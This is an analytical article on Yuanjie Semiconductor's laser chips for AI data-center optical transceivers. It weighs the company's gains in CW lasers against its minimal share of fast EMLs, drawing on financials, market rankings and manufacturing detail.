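# Yuanjie Semiconductor and China's domestic laser chips for AI optical transceivers

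## Yuanjie and the laser chips inside optical transceivers

Yuanjie Semiconductor Technology (源杰科技) is a Chinese maker of laser chips, the small semiconductor devices that produce the light in fiber-optic equipment. Its headquarters and factories are in the Xi'an area of Shaanxi province, and its shares have traded since 2022 on the STAR Market, Shanghai's technology board. For its first decade it sold mainly lasers for mobile and home-broadband networks. Its recent growth comes from continuous-wave (CW) lasers, which go into optical transceivers, the plug-in units that link servers in AI data centers. The established suppliers of transceiver lasers are Lumentum, Broadcom and Coherent of the United States and Sumitomo Electric and Mitsubishi Electric of Japan. How far Yuanjie has replaced them depends a good deal on the type of laser, because transceiver makers use two designs that need quite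 different chips.

### Why AI clusters use light

No single server has enough computing power or memory to train a large AI model, so operators spread the training over thousands of processors that must constantly exchange data. Within a server, most of that data still travels as electrical signals through copper, which works less well as speed or distance increases. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026), a paper on silicon optics, attributes the growing difficulty to the move from 100 to 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on each lane (one data channel of a link). Light in a glass fiber fades far more slowly than an electrical signal in copper, so operators use fiber for the longer runs between racks.

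An optical transceiver sits at each end of such a link and receives electrical signals from a switch or server. Marvell's *Inside the 1.6T DR8 PIC* describes an arrangement in which a signal processor conditions those signals and an optical chip then turns them into light. At the far end, a photodetector turns the light back into current. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* points out that at 200 Gb/s per lane, the modulator, the detector and their circuits can themselves limit the signal. Correcting for that uses power and adds delay.

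Lumentum's *1.6T 2×DR4 TRO OSFP Transceiver Module* describes a typical recent unit with eight lanes at 212.5 Gb/s each, a reach of up to 500 meters and a power draw of about 16 watts. The lanes total 1.7 terabits per second, and the excess over the nominal 1.6 carries error-correction codes and other overhead. Each lane uses PAM4, a format with four brightness levels, so each symbol encodes two bits. A lane therefore sends 106.25 billion symbols a second, or one every 9.4 picoseconds. The two designs differ in which component sets the brightness for each symbol.

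### Two ways to put data on light

Both designs start from a distributed feedback (DFB) laser built on a crystal of indium phosphide (InP). Current flows through very thin layers in the crystal, called quantum wells, where electrons release energy as light. Light passing through these layers triggers the emission of more light at the same wavelength, and reflections send it back through them until it builds into a beam.

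In the simplest semiconductor laser, the Fabry-Pérot type, only the two end faces of the chip reflect the light, and the laser emits several wavelengths at once. These travel through fiber at slightly different speeds, so the pulses gradually spread and overlap. A DFB laser has a fine grating along its length that strongly reflects the wavelength satisfying λ = 2nΛ, where Λ is the spacing of the grating's lines and n is the effective refractive index of the crystal. For light of 1,310 nanometers, a common choice in data centers, and an index of about 3.2, the lines must be about 205 nanometers apart. A one-nanometer error in the spacing would shift the wavelength by more than six nanometers.

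The cheapest way to write data onto this light is to vary the laser's own current. Yuanjie sells DFB lasers that work this way at up to 50 Gb/s. At higher speeds, the charge inside the laser cannot change fast enough, and the wavelength shifts as the current changes. Designers of faster lanes therefore keep the laser at a constant level and vary the light after it leaves the laser.

An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) generates and modulates light on one InP chip. Its DFB section shines a steady beam into a modulator a fraction of a millimeter long. *Graphene Electro-Absorption Modulators for Energy-Efficient and High-Speed Optical Transceivers* (2025) describes the principle behind all such modulators, which is that an electric field changes how much light a material absorbs. The modulator lets most of the light through at low voltage and absorbs most of it at higher voltage, and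 two settings in between complete the four levels of PAM4. The modulated beam then goes through a lens into the fiber. In *Advanced Fabrication of 56 Gbaud Electro-Absorption Modulated Laser (EML) Chips*, Xu (2025) reported a 100G EML with an output of 10 milliwatts (mW), a bandwidth above 40 gigahertz and an extinction ratio of 10 decibels, meaning the "on" level was ten times as strong as the "off" level.

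This compactness makes the chip harder to manufacture. The laser and modulator sections need quantum wells of different composition. The maker grows the first set, etches part of it away and grows the second set against the cut edge. The joint must be nearly free of defects, or it will scatter light and age badly. Stray capacitance in the modulator must also be very low, because it slows the response to the voltage.

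In the other design, silicon photonics, the high-speed modulation happens on a silicon chip rather than on the laser chip. Silicon makes good waveguides and modulators, and chip factories can produce them with mature processes, but silicon hardly emits light. The light therefore comes from a separate CW laser, a DFB laser with no modulator attached, which shines into the edge of the silicon chip. A splitter on the chip divides the beam, and each branch passes through its own modulator and out to the fiber. A common type of modulator, the Mach-Zehnder, splits the light again between two arms, uses a voltage to delay the light in one arm relative to the other, and recombines the two so that they add up or cancel.

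The laser in this design supplies light but doesn't encode data. It has to be powerful, steady and long-lived, and its light has to enter a silicon waveguide much narrower than the beam. Yuanjie shapes the end of some of its chips so that the light leaves in a narrower cone, which reduces the need for costly coupling lenses. It also adds a structure at the exit that protects the laser from light reflected back by the fiber or silicon, a job otherwise done by a separate part called an isolator.

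### How many lasers, and how strong

A 400G transceiver has four lanes of 100 Gb/s. The EML design uses four 100G EMLs, and the silicon photonics design typically uses two CW lasers of 50 or 70 mW. A 1.6T transceiver uses eight 200G EMLs or four CW lasers of 70 or 100 mW. At both speeds, one CW laser supplies two lanes. Converge Digest's *OpenLight Samples 1.6Tbps Silicon Photonics PIC with Integrated Lasers and Modulators* (2025) describes a chip with the same ratio, with four DFB lasers and eight modulators. OpenLight, which designs silicon photonics chips, bonds the lasers into the chip, so its customers would not need to buy separate CW lasers and the product could compete with Yuanjie's.

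Sharing has a cost in light. The power that reaches the fiber on one lane is

P(fiber) = P(laser) ÷ N × 10^(−L/10)

where N is the number of lanes on one laser and L is the sum of all other losses in decibels. With two lanes per laser, a 70 mW chip starts each lane off with 35 mW and a 100 mW chip with 50 mW. Then come the losses at the junction between laser and silicon, in the waveguides and the modulator, and at the exit to the fiber. These vary from design to design. Suppose they total 9 decibels, a factor of about eight. The 70 mW laser would then put 4.4 mW into each fiber and the 100 mW laser 6.3 mW. The receiver needs enough light to tell four levels apart, so a stronger laser lets the transceiver maker tolerate a lossier silicon chip, or reach further, or hang more lanes on each laser. This is why the trade grades CW lasers by output power, where it grades EMLs by data rate.

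Experiments have shared one laser among more modulators than products do. In *Net 3.2 Tbps 225 Gbaud PAM4 O-Band IM/DD 2 km Transmission* (2025), one 23 dBm (about 200 mW) laser fed eight modulators through splitters. An even split would give each modulator about 25 mW, the same as each lane gets when a 50 mW laser feeds two. The modulators were lithium niobate rather than silicon, and the team drove them one at a time, so the experiment is better evidence for the light-sharing scheme than for a finished transceiver.

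Heat is a problem for high-power lasers because a laser gets less efficient as it warms up, and a cooler inside the transceiver would use part of the power budget. Converge Digest's *Coherent Intros CW Lasers for 800G and 1.6T Optical Transceivers* (2024) reported that Coherent's 70 mW laser would run at up to 85°C without a cooler or an airtight package. Yuanjie's 70 mW laser is in the same power class. A CW laser is simpler than an EML because it has no modulator, but it is still hard to make one that holds its output for years in a hot, unsealed transceiver.

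The silicon photonics design is attractive to transceiver makers because, at 1.6T, it needs half as many InP chips as the EML design, and none of them has to switch at 200 Gb/s. Silicon photonics accounted for about 29% of revenue from data-center optical links in 2024 and an estimated 38% in 2025. Optics & Photonics News, in *NVIDIA Looks to Co-Packaged Optics for AI Factories*, reported NVIDIA's estimate that one AI data center can use up to 2.4 million transceivers. If all of them were 1.6T units, the site would need 9.6 million CW lasers or 19.2 million EMLs. NVIDIA gave its figure while promoting switches that do away with plug-in transceivers, so it is best read as an upper limit.

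### Making a laser chip

Production begins with epitaxy, in which thin crystal layers are grown on InP wafers that Yuanjie buys from outside suppliers. Gases containing indium, phosphorus and other elements react on the hot surface and deposit the quantum wells, each a few nanometers thick. Small errors in thickness or composition change the laser's wavelength and efficiency, and no later step can repair them.

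The maker then forms the grating. An electron beam draws the pattern in a coating on the wafer, etching cuts it into the crystal, and a second round of epitaxy buries it. An older method exposes the whole pattern at once with two interfering light beams. It is quick but produces only evenly spaced lines, and a perfectly regular grating can favor two wavelengths equally. With an electron beam, the maker can add a small offset, called a phase shift, so that the laser settles on one wavelength.

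Photolithography and etching then define the waveguide, a stripe a few microns wide that confines the light. Yuanjie surrounds the stripe with regrown crystal in high-power chips, which helps them turn current into light more efficiently, and can leave it standing as a ridge in high-speed chips. Next, the factory thins the wafer and adds metal contacts for the current.

The manufacturer then breaks the wafer into bars along its crystal planes, which exposes the end faces, or facets, of the lasers. The back facet gets a highly reflective coating and the front a transparent one, so nearly all the light leaves through the front. In an unsealed transceiver, these coatings must also keep out moisture and oxygen.

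Then the factory measures each chip, adds high-frequency tests for those that carry data, and runs aging tests under stress to find designs and batches that would fail early. Xu's EML went through 500 hours of aging, about three weeks. Customers have good reason to insist on aging tests. NVIDIA says lasers are the components most likely to fail in its switches with co-packaged optics (optics mounted beside the switch chip), and it puts them in separate front-panel modules that a technician can swap.

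A CW laser goes through hundreds of process steps, and small losses compound. If each of 300 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 74% of the chips would survive to the end. Most laser makers therefore run the process themselves. The industry calls such a firm an integrated device manufacturer, which the *Glossary of Technical Terms* in Yuanjie's 2026 application for a Hong Kong listing defines as one that handles design, manufacturing, packaging, testing and sales. A silicon photonics designer can send its drawings to a contract factory, as OpenLight does with Tower Semiconductor, but few contract factories offer the full sequence for InP lasers. A laser's design is also hard to separate from the process, because the right grating spacing depends on the layers that a particular machine actually grows. A company with its own line can change a recipe and see the effect on its next wafers,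 but it has to pay for the machines and order them well before it knows how many chips it will sell.

Yuanjie fits this pattern closely, though it hires outside firms to package some of its chips. Of its 716 employees in 2025, 535 worked in manufacturing and 106 in research and development.

### Zhang Xingang's company

Zhang Xingang founded Yuanjie in January 2013 and still runs it as chairman and general manager. He studied materials science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and received a doctorate in it from the University of Southern California in 2001. He then worked in the US optical industry, first at Luminent and later at Source Photonics, where he was research and development director. Source Photonics was formed by a merger between Fiberxon and LuminentOIC, Luminent's successor, according to *Directors and Senior Management*, a chapter of the Hong Kong application. Pan Yen-Ting,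 who oversees product development at Yuanjie, also came from Source Photonics, in 2015. Their experience at an established transceiver business probably helps explain how a small firm in Shaanxi could set up a complete laser process.

Yuanjie's early products were DFB lasers at 2.5 and 10 Gb/s for fiber broadband, followed by 25 Gb/s versions for 5G base stations. These chips are cheap and sell by the tens of millions. Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, invested in 2020, and Yuanjie listed on the STAR Market in 2022. In July 2024 the Shaanxi bureau of China's securities commission ordered corrections because Yuanjie had booked some revenue too early in its 2022 accounts and had spent money raised for a production line on staff costs. The company says both were unintentional and the sums immaterial, and *Directors and Senior Management* notes that the order contained no finding of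 fraud. In March 2026 Yuanjie applied for a second listing, in Hong Kong.

Yuanjie's catalog now ranges from 2.5G broadband lasers to parts for 1.6T transceivers. For data centers, it offers DFB lasers at 25 and 50 Gb/s, EMLs at 100 and 200 Gb/s, and CW lasers at 50, 70 and 100 mW. The company is also developing a 300 mW CW laser for optics that sit beside or close to the switch chip. A chip's presence in the catalog is little indication of its sales volume. CW lasers pushed Yuanjie's data-center revenue past its telecom revenue in 2025.

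## The case that Yuanjie has displaced US and Japanese lasers

Yuanjie's supporters argue that it has taken a large part of the CW laser market from the US and Japanese firms that long supplied transceiver makers. The company says it is one of the few in the world that can deliver CW lasers on a scale of ten million a year. Investors have at times found the argument convincing, though the share price is a weaker guide than sales to what transceiver makers buy. In April 2026 Yuanjie's shares overtook those of the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai to become the highest-priced in mainland China, but by mid-November they had fallen more than 60% from their peak, as 黄 reported in *源杰科技，拿下超17亿元光芯片大单！* (2026).

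### Revenue and profit

In 2023, a weak year for telecom orders, Yuanjie had revenue of RMB 144.4 million and a net profit of RMB 19.5 million. Telecom demand recovered in 2024 and lifted revenue to RMB 252.2 million, but lower telecom prices and higher research spending caused a loss of RMB 6.1 million. In 2025 revenue reached RMB 601.4 million and net profit RMB 190.9 million. In the first nine months of 2026 revenue was RMB 1.609 billion (about US$240 million) and net profit RMB 1.024 billion, according to the figures 黄 gives from Yuanjie's third-quarter report.

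Yuanjie's quarterly revenue rose from RMB 178 million in the third quarter of 2025 to about RMB 218 million in the fourth, then to roughly RMB 355 million, RMB 570 million and RMB 684 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Growth slowed to 20% in the latest quarter. Limited capacity is a likelier cause than weak demand, since Yuanjie was already using 90.1% of its capacity in 2025. At a briefing on December 2, executives said they could see strong customer demand for the next two years, as 金融界 reported in *源杰科技前三季度归母净利增866.88%，称未来两年客户需求能见度高* (2026).

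Part of Yuanjie's 2026 profit came from its stake in a private fund, not from selling lasers. The fund invests mainly in optical-link companies, which rose in value. 黄 (2026), in *三日跌超30%！源杰科技连夜报喜*, puts the resulting gain at RMB 92 million in the first half. Excluding one-off items of this kind, profit for the nine months was RMB 924 million.

Customers seem to have largely paid for these sales, which matters because regulators had faulted Yuanjie for booking some 2022 revenue too early. Yuanjie's operations brought in RMB 863 million of cash over the nine months, or 93% of its profit excluding one-off items.

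Yuanjie's margins are remarkable for a component maker. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 23.4% in 2024 to 55.7% in 2025. 中财网's *源杰科技业绩暴增867% CPO/NPO激光器明年批量出货* (2026), a summary of broker research, gives 81.7% for the first nine months of 2026, and 中财网's *源杰科技CW产能放量 AI光模块需求爆发* (2026) gives 83.4% for the third quarter alone. The nine-month figure fits the rest of the accounts. It implies a gross profit of about RMB 1.31 billion, while pre-tax profit was RMB 1.18 billion including the investment gain. Excluding that gain, the difference leaves around RMB 230 million for selling, administration and research, which is plausible given that Yuanjie spent RMB 150 million on these in all of 2025.

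### More chips at nearly the same price

Data-center chips account for almost all of the growth up to 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center chips: revenue (RMB million) | 4.6 | 48.0 | 393.3 |
| Data-center chips: units sold (million) | 0.2 | 2.3 | 17.7 |
| Data-center chips: average price (RMB) | 20.5 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Data-center chips: gross margin | 25.2% | 62.1% | 71.3% |
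| Telecom chips: revenue (RMB million) | 133.1 | 202.3 | 206.5 |
| Telecom chips: units sold (million) | 28.0 | 49.9 | 35.7 |
| Telecom chips: average price (RMB) | 4.7 | 4.1 | 5.8 |

Data-center revenue rose by RMB 345 million between 2024 and 2025. At the 2024 price, the extra 15.4 million data-center chips would have brought in RMB 324 million, so volume accounts for about 94% of the increase and higher prices for the rest. Yuanjie's total chip sales barely grew, from 52.2 million to 53.4 million. The company cut back on cheap telecom lasers and put its resources into chips that sell for about four times as much.

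A newcomer that wins business by undercutting its rivals would normally have a falling average price, but Yuanjie's rose by about 6%. Its margin widened mainly because the production cost of a data-center chip fell from about RMB 8.0 to RMB 6.4. The average price covers several products, though, so if customers moved from 50 mW lasers to 70 and 100 mW ones, the price of any given laser may have fallen even as the average rose.

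These volumes are large enough to matter to the transceiver industry. Each transceiver uses two to four CW lasers, so 17.7 million chips would equip at most about 4.4 million to 8.9 million transceivers. On NVIDIA's high estimate of 2.4 million transceivers per AI data center, that would supply roughly two to four data centers. The true numbers are lower because some of the chips were other types of laser and transceiver makers lose some in assembly.

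Yuanjie told investors that its 2026 growth came mainly from large shipments to data centers, especially of CW lasers, according to 证券时报's *A股昔日“股王”，突发公告* (2026).

### Second place in lasers for silicon photonics

The best evidence that Yuanjie competes directly with the foreign suppliers is a ranking by CIC, a consultancy founded in Hong Kong. It covers lasers for silicon photonics products of 400G and above, which in practice means CW lasers, and ranks suppliers by 2025 revenue. CIC uses letters instead of names for the other suppliers, but their founding dates, home countries and stock exchanges match the companies below.

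| Supplier | 2025 external sales (RMB million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese firm, probably Sumitomo Electric | 500 | 31.7% |
| Yuanjie | 380 | 23.6% |
| US firm, probably Broadcom | 280 | 17.6% |
| US firm, probably Lumentum | 180 | 11.1% |
| Japanese firm, probably Mitsubishi Electric | 80 | 5.0% |
| Others | 170 | 10.9% |

Yuanjie sold almost no data-center chips in 2023, but two years later it was outselling both US firms in this category. If it charges less than its foreign rivals, its share of chips sold would be even higher than its share of revenue.

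Yuanjie commissioned the CIC report behind this ranking for RMB 450,000. Companies applying to list in Hong Kong routinely buy such reports, so the fee is no sign of manipulation. CIC based its figures on annual reports and interviews with industry experts, but few laser makers publish their CW sales separately, so the interviews probably had to fill the gaps. CIC also counts only external sales, which leaves out the lasers that Coherent puts into its own transceivers. Yuanjie's share of all CW lasers in use is therefore lower than 23.6%, but the ranking doesn't show by how much.

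Yuanjie took market share from competitors in 2025, but the market grew so fast that foreign suppliers almost certainly still sold more CW lasers than the year before. CIC estimates that sales of CW lasers, including those that transceiver makers produce for themselves, rose roughly fivefold, from about US$40 million in 2024 to about US$200 million in 2025. Yuanjie's data-center revenue grew eightfold over the same period. If it had only kept pace with the market, this revenue would have reached about RMB 240 million. The remaining RMB 150 million or so would otherwise have gone to competitors.

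第一财经's *壹评级：源杰科技获17亿大单，印证光芯片高景气* (2026), a note from a Chinese financial news outlet's rating service, praises Yuanjie as the leading domestic supplier but says it mainly takes overflow orders from the foreign leaders. On this view, transceiver makers came to Yuanjie because Sumitomo, Broadcom and Lumentum could not make enough lasers. Yuanjie similarly attributes its 2025 growth to a global shortage of CW lasers, as well as to the quality of its products.

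CIC's ranking stops at 2025, but CIC forecast that the CW market would reach US$0.9 billion, or about RMB 6 billion, in 2026. Yuanjie's revenue for the first nine months of that year alone equals a little over a quarter of the forecast, though some of that revenue came from telecom chips. Unless the market has far outgrown the forecast, Yuanjie has probably held its share or increased it.

### Why a qualified supplier tends to stay

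If Yuanjie is getting orders only because foreign firms lack the capacity to fill them, it could lose those orders once the foreign firms expand. The main reason to expect Yuanjie to keep them is the way transceiver makers approve a laser.

Approval begins with technical discussions, because a laser has many parameters that must suit the customer's optical design. Yuanjie then designs the chip, chooses materials, makes samples and tests their performance and reliability. The customer runs its own evaluation and, if the results are good, places a small trial order. It moves to mass purchasing only after several successful production runs. Cloud companies also set strict requirements for the transceivers they buy, so changing the laser can affect whether they approve a transceiver.

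A customer that wants to replace an approved laser has to repeat much of this work and risks the new chip failing in the field. Such a failure costs far more than the laser itself, which sells for about RMB 22, so the savings from a cheaper chip are small by comparison. Transceiver makers therefore rarely drop a supplier that delivers on time and at the agreed quality.

Contracts do much less to keep customers with Yuanjie. Its direct sales agreements typically have no fixed term, and the two sides negotiate prices. A buyer can order less from Yuanjie and more from another supplier it has already approved. Large transceiver makers have strong reason to approve more than one supplier because these lasers have been scarce.

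The same approval process had long protected the US and Japanese firms. Silicon photonics gave Yuanjie an opening, because transceiver makers moving to the new design had to test and approve CW lasers from every supplier, including existing ones. Yuanjie had lasers ready during a shortage. It had also been selling to its largest customer since 2018, years before that customer needed CW lasers in large numbers.

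CIC calculates that Yuanjie's direct customers accounted for more than 80% of the transceivers sold worldwide in 2025. This shows that Yuanjie sells to nearly all the big buyers, but not how many of their lasers it supplies. All of a customer's transceivers count towards the 80%, whether it buys a small batch of telecom chips from Yuanjie or millions of CW lasers.

Almost all of Yuanjie's revenue comes from mainland China, where much of the world's transceiver production takes place. Yicai's *China's Yuanjie Jumps on USD637.5 Million Plan to Boost Laser Chip Capacity* credited the growth in early 2026 to data-center construction in China, but the end users of Yuanjie's lasers also include foreign cloud companies. So far, Yuanjie has won business from Chinese transceiver makers that sell at home and abroad, but it has yet to show that it can win comparable business from transceiver makers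 elsewhere.

### The order from Customer B

On November 13, 2026, Yuanjie announced an order for high-power laser chips worth RMB 1.744 billion before tax. Citing confidentiality, it identified the buyer only as "Customer B". The order is 1.08 times Yuanjie's revenue for the first nine months of the year, as 东方财富网's *光芯片“产能竞赛”升温，源杰科技一年三度扩产* (2026) points out, and nearly three times its revenue for all of 2025. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Yuanjie would need more than seven months of its entire output to fill the order.

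第一财经 estimates that the order covers about 50 million CW lasers, enough for about 18 million transceivers of 800G and 1.6T. Fifty million lasers would be almost three times the number of data-center chips Yuanjie sold to all its customers in 2025. However, the number of chips is much less certain than the value of the order. The estimate implies a price of about RMB 35 per laser, well above the 2025 average of RMB 22.2. A higher price is plausible for more powerful chips in a shortage, but at the 2025 average the same money would buy nearly 79 million lasers.

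Yuanjie's supporters see the order as evidence that the company is getting more than overflow demand, because a buyer that expected Sumitomo or Lumentum to meet its needs soon would be unlikely to commit RMB 1.7 billion to a Chinese supplier. However, the terms that 黄 describes are looser than the headline figure suggests. The parties may adjust some of the product models, and the order has no announced end date, running until both sides have met their obligations. Yuanjie warned that the order could be changed, suspended or terminated, and that deliveries depend on how quickly it can raise production. The announcement is strong evidence of demand, but Yuanjie can book the revenue only as it delivers the chips.

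### Dependence on a few buyers

The biggest weakness in the case is its heavy dependence on one customer. Yuanjie's five largest customers provided 55.6% of revenue in 2023, 59.1% in 2024 and 71.8% in 2025. Most of that increase came from a buyer it calls Customer F, which spent RMB 41.3 million in 2024 and RMB 320.8 million in 2025. Customer F's share of revenue rose from 16.4% to 53.4%, while the next-largest customer in 2025 accounted for 6.6%.

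Yuanjie describes Customer F as a leading transceiver maker that is headquartered in Shandong, listed in Shenzhen and expanding into automotive systems. The description fits Zhongji Innolight, one of the world's largest transceiver makers. Yuanjie says Customer F was among the first to use CW lasers in silicon photonics products on a large scale.

Customer F accounted for 80% of Yuanjie's revenue growth in 2025. Revenue from all other customers rose 33%, from RMB 211 million to RMB 281 million, while the market grew fivefold. If everything Customer F bought was for data centers, the other customers spent only about RMB 72 million on Yuanjie's data-center chips. That amount alone would have put Yuanjie roughly level with the fifth-placed firm in CIC's table. Its second place in 2025 therefore reflects one transceiver maker's purchases more than a general shift away from foreign lasers.

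Yuanjie replies that a few large companies dominate the transceiver industry, so any successful laser supplier will have concentrated sales. It also argues that Customer F depends on Yuanjie in turn, because few firms can supply CW lasers in such numbers. Both points are fair, but the second depends on the shortage and will weaken as other suppliers expand. Innolight's prospects are good for now, with orders from its main customers covering nearly all of 2027, according to 东方财富网.

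It is unclear whether the November order reduces this dependence, because Customer B's identity is unknown. In Yuanjie's customer lists for 2023 to 2025, "Customer B" is a Guangdong maker of electronic components, but that firm bought only RMB 21.1 million of chips in 2025 and seems unlikely to have placed an order more than 80 times as large. 第一财经 expects the order to improve Yuanjie's customer mix, which would make sense if the buyer is new or was previously small. If the buyer is Customer F under another letter, the order makes customer concentration worse.

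Yuanjie says the order will not make it dependent on the buyer, but that is hard to reconcile with the order's size. If Yuanjie delivers all of it within a year and total sales stay at the third-quarter rate, Customer B would account for about 64% of sales. If the order instead adds to sales at that rate, the share would be about 39%.

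## The case that the displacement stops at the simpler chips

Sceptics acknowledge Yuanjie's sales of CW lasers but argue that these are the easier product and were still a small part of the market in 2025. Transceiver makers spent more than four times as much on fast EMLs that year, and almost none of that money went to Yuanjie.

### A small share outside silicon photonics

CIC ranked Yuanjie second in silicon photonics, with 23.6%, but sixth in 2025 external sales both of all laser chips and of chips for products of 400G and above. CIC again withholds the other companies' names, so those below are inferred from its descriptions. The last column subtracts each company's silicon photonics sales from its sales for 400G and above. CIC counts only CW lasers of at least 50 mW and EMLs of at least 100G in the 400G-and-above category, so the remainder should be these EMLs.

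| Supplier (RMB million, 2025) | All laser chips | For 400G and above | Fast EMLs, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumentum | 3,240 | 2,880 | 2,700 |
| Broadcom | 2,810 | 1,880 | 1,600 |
| Mitsubishi Electric | 2,590 | 700 | 620 |
| Sumitomo Electric | 2,570 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Coherent | 720 | 450 | 370–450 |
| Yuanjie | 600 | 380 | about 0 |
| Others | 6,820 | 440 | 270–350 |
| Total | 19,350 | 8,730 | 7,140 |

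The five foreign companies had 61.6% of all external sales and about 91% of external sales for 400G and above. Yuanjie had 3.1% and 4.3%, respectively. Its lead among Chinese suppliers was also narrow, since a private company in Guangdong sold RMB 570 million of laser chips.

The last column is the sceptics' best evidence. Yuanjie sold about RMB 380 million of lasers for 400G and above, and lasers for silicon photonics account for about RMB 380 million of that, which leaves nothing for EMLs in a market worth RMB 7.1 billion. CIC rounds to the nearest RMB 10 million, so rounding could hide up to RMB 10 million of EML sales, but that would be only 0.14% of the market. Yuanjie's accounts are consistent with this, since they show data-center revenue of RMB 393 million, which means that all its data-center products except CW lasers, including its older 25G and 50G DFB lasers, brought in only about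 RMB 13 million. Yuanjie does sell EMLs for home broadband, but these are mostly 10G chips and belong to a different market.

### Why a fast EML is harder to make

An EML needs a laser as steady and long-lived as a CW laser. It also needs a modulator, built on the same crystal, that can reset the light's brightness up to 106 billion times a second.

The laser and modulator have to match closely. The maker tunes the modulator to absorb at slightly shorter wavelengths than the laser emits, so that a volt or two makes it block the laser's light. Heat upsets this match because the edge of the modulator's absorption band typically moves by about 0.5 nanometers per degree, while the laser's wavelength moves by only about 0.1. If the chip warms by 40 degrees, the gap between them narrows by about 16 nanometers, and the modulator starts to absorb light that it should let through.

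Speed adds a second constraint. To a first approximation, the highest frequency a modulator can follow is

f = 1 ÷ (2πRC)

where R is the resistance of the circuit and C is the modulator's capacitance. A 200G lane needs a bandwidth of roughly half its symbol rate, or 53 gigahertz. With a resistance of 50 ohms, the capacitance must then stay below about 60 femtofarads (quadrillionths of a farad), half of what a 100G lane allows. The simplest way to reduce capacitance is to shorten the modulator, but a shorter modulator absorbs less light, which brings the four brightness levels closer together. A maker that has mastered 100G EMLs therefore still has a lot to solve at 200G.

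The extra structure also adds processing steps. According to 锦缎研究院's *FCC阴影下，中国光芯片的生死竞速* (2026), a column on a Chinese investment site, these chips need more than twice as many masking steps (which print patterns on the wafer) as a standard CW laser. If each step ruined one chip in a thousand, going from 300 steps to 600 would cut the share of surviving chips from 74% to 55%.

Reliable yield figures are hard to find. A 锦缎研究院 column puts foreign makers' yield on 100G EMLs at 75–85% and Chinese makers' at about half that, which would roughly double the processing cost of each good Chinese chip. However, the column cites no source and gives inconsistent yields for 200G EMLs, 40–50% in one passage and 10–20% in another. It also credits five foreign firms with 64.8% of the laser-chip market, but in CIC's ranking that is the combined share of those five and Yuanjie. Chinese makers probably have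 lower EML yields, since they have made far fewer of these chips, but the size of the gap is unknown.

CW lasers are only relatively simple. Yuanjie measures output in standard units, each equivalent to making one ordinary DFB laser. In 2025 it produced 103.9 million units but sold only 53.4 million chips. If each telecom chip counts as one unit, the data-center chips, nearly all of them CW lasers, took almost four units each. That is probably an overestimate, because output includes unsold chips, but a CW laser clearly uses much more factory capacity than the broadband lasers on which the company built its business.

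### What Yuanjie ships and what customers are still testing

CIC's rankings stop at 2025, and Yuanjie has since begun to sell fast EMLs. The position in late 2026 was as follows.

| Chip | Main use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| CW laser, 70 and 100 mW | 800G and 1.6T silicon photonics | Volume sales |
| CW laser, 120 mW | Near-packaged optics | Development |
| CW laser, 300 mW and above | Co-packaged optics | Customer validation |
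| 100G EML | 400G and 800G transceivers | Batch shipments |
| 200G EML | 1.6T transceivers | Customer validation |

Yuanjie finished designing its 100G EML in the first half of 2024. A year later the chip had passed customer validation, according to a broker's note, *半年业绩高增，CW新品和 EML 有望进一步带动业绩* (2025). 每日经济新闻 reported in *源杰科技：100G PAM4 EML产品已批量出货* (2026) that the chip was shipping in batches by November 2026. Yuanjie gave no quantity, and "batch shipments" can mean anything from thousands of chips to millions. On December 2, Yuanjie's executives again described EML shipments as mainly 100G chips for 400G and 800G transceivers, 证券时报 reported.

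The 200G EML matters more for the future and is further from volume sales. Yuanjie announced it in the first half of 2025 and lists it in its catalog, but customers were still validating it in November 2026. Until they approve it, Yuanjie can sell CW lasers for 1.6T transceivers but can't supply transceiver makers that have chosen the EML design.

Demand is moving toward 200G because the switch chips that connect to the transceivers are getting faster. The brokerage KGI (凱基, 2026) points to Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, which has 512 channels of 100 Gb/s, and a version of its successor, Tomahawk 6, with 512 channels of 200 Gb/s. Each of the faster channels can feed a 200G EML directly. At Lumentum, 200G chips made up only 10% of EML revenue in the last quarter of 2025, but the share has been rising.

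According to 凱基, Lumentum is the only company that ships 200G EMLs in stable volume, and even Coherent has to buy from it. Yuanjie's lack of a volume 200G product therefore looks less like a specifically Chinese weakness, since Coherent, a US company with decades of experience in lasers, has also struggled to make enough. Lumentum's position also shows how much the foreign lead in EMLs depends on a single supplier.

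### Did foreign makers leave the CW market open?

The sceptics argue that Yuanjie grew quickly in CW lasers partly because its rivals had more profitable uses for their factories. EMLs and CW lasers need the same InP wafers and many of the same machines, so a maker that is short of capacity has to choose between them. 锦缎研究院 says foreign makers prioritise 200G EMLs, then 100G EMLs, then CW lasers, because EMLs earn higher margins. It expects this to leave an opening for Chinese firms from 2026 to 2028.

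CIC's numbers are consistent with that account. In 2025, CW lasers made up about 6% of Lumentum's external sales for products of 400G and above, 11% of Mitsubishi's, 15% of Broadcom's and 25% of Sumitomo's, compared with practically all of Yuanjie's. Firms with long-standing EML customers would sell mostly EMLs anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that the foreign makers held back. But Lumentum sold 15 times as much in fast EMLs as in CW lasers, so moving a tenth of its EML business to CW lasers would have more than doubled its CW sales. Yuanjie's second place depended in part on Lumentum's decision not to make that shift.

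Yuanjie has made the opposite choice, saying in November 2026 that it would give more of its capacity to CW lasers because demand for them was growing faster, according to 第一财经's *源杰科技：100G PAM4 EML产品已批量出货* (2026). Its low EML sales in 2026 are therefore partly a business decision, and a reasonable one for a company that already earned a 71% gross margin on data-center chips in 2025. That doesn't explain its low EML sales in 2025, when its 100G EML had only just passed validation. Laser makers improve their yields largely by making more chips, so if Yuanjie reserves its lines for CW lasers, its EML yields will improve more slowly than Lumentum's.

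### Other Chinese makers are level or ahead in EMLs

At least two other Chinese firms have reached a similar stage in EMLs, so Yuanjie lacks the lead over domestic rivals that it has in CW lasers. Its near-zero EML share in 2025 may therefore not be due only to the late start of the whole Chinese industry.

Everbright Photonics (长光华芯), a laser maker in Suzhou, was delivering 100G EMLs in continuous batches in June 2026 while customers validated its 200G version, according to 每日经济新闻's *长光华芯：200G EML芯片处于客户验证阶段* (2026). Yuanjie reported the same status five months later. Neither company has said how many it ships, so Everbright's earlier announcement doesn't mean it sells more.

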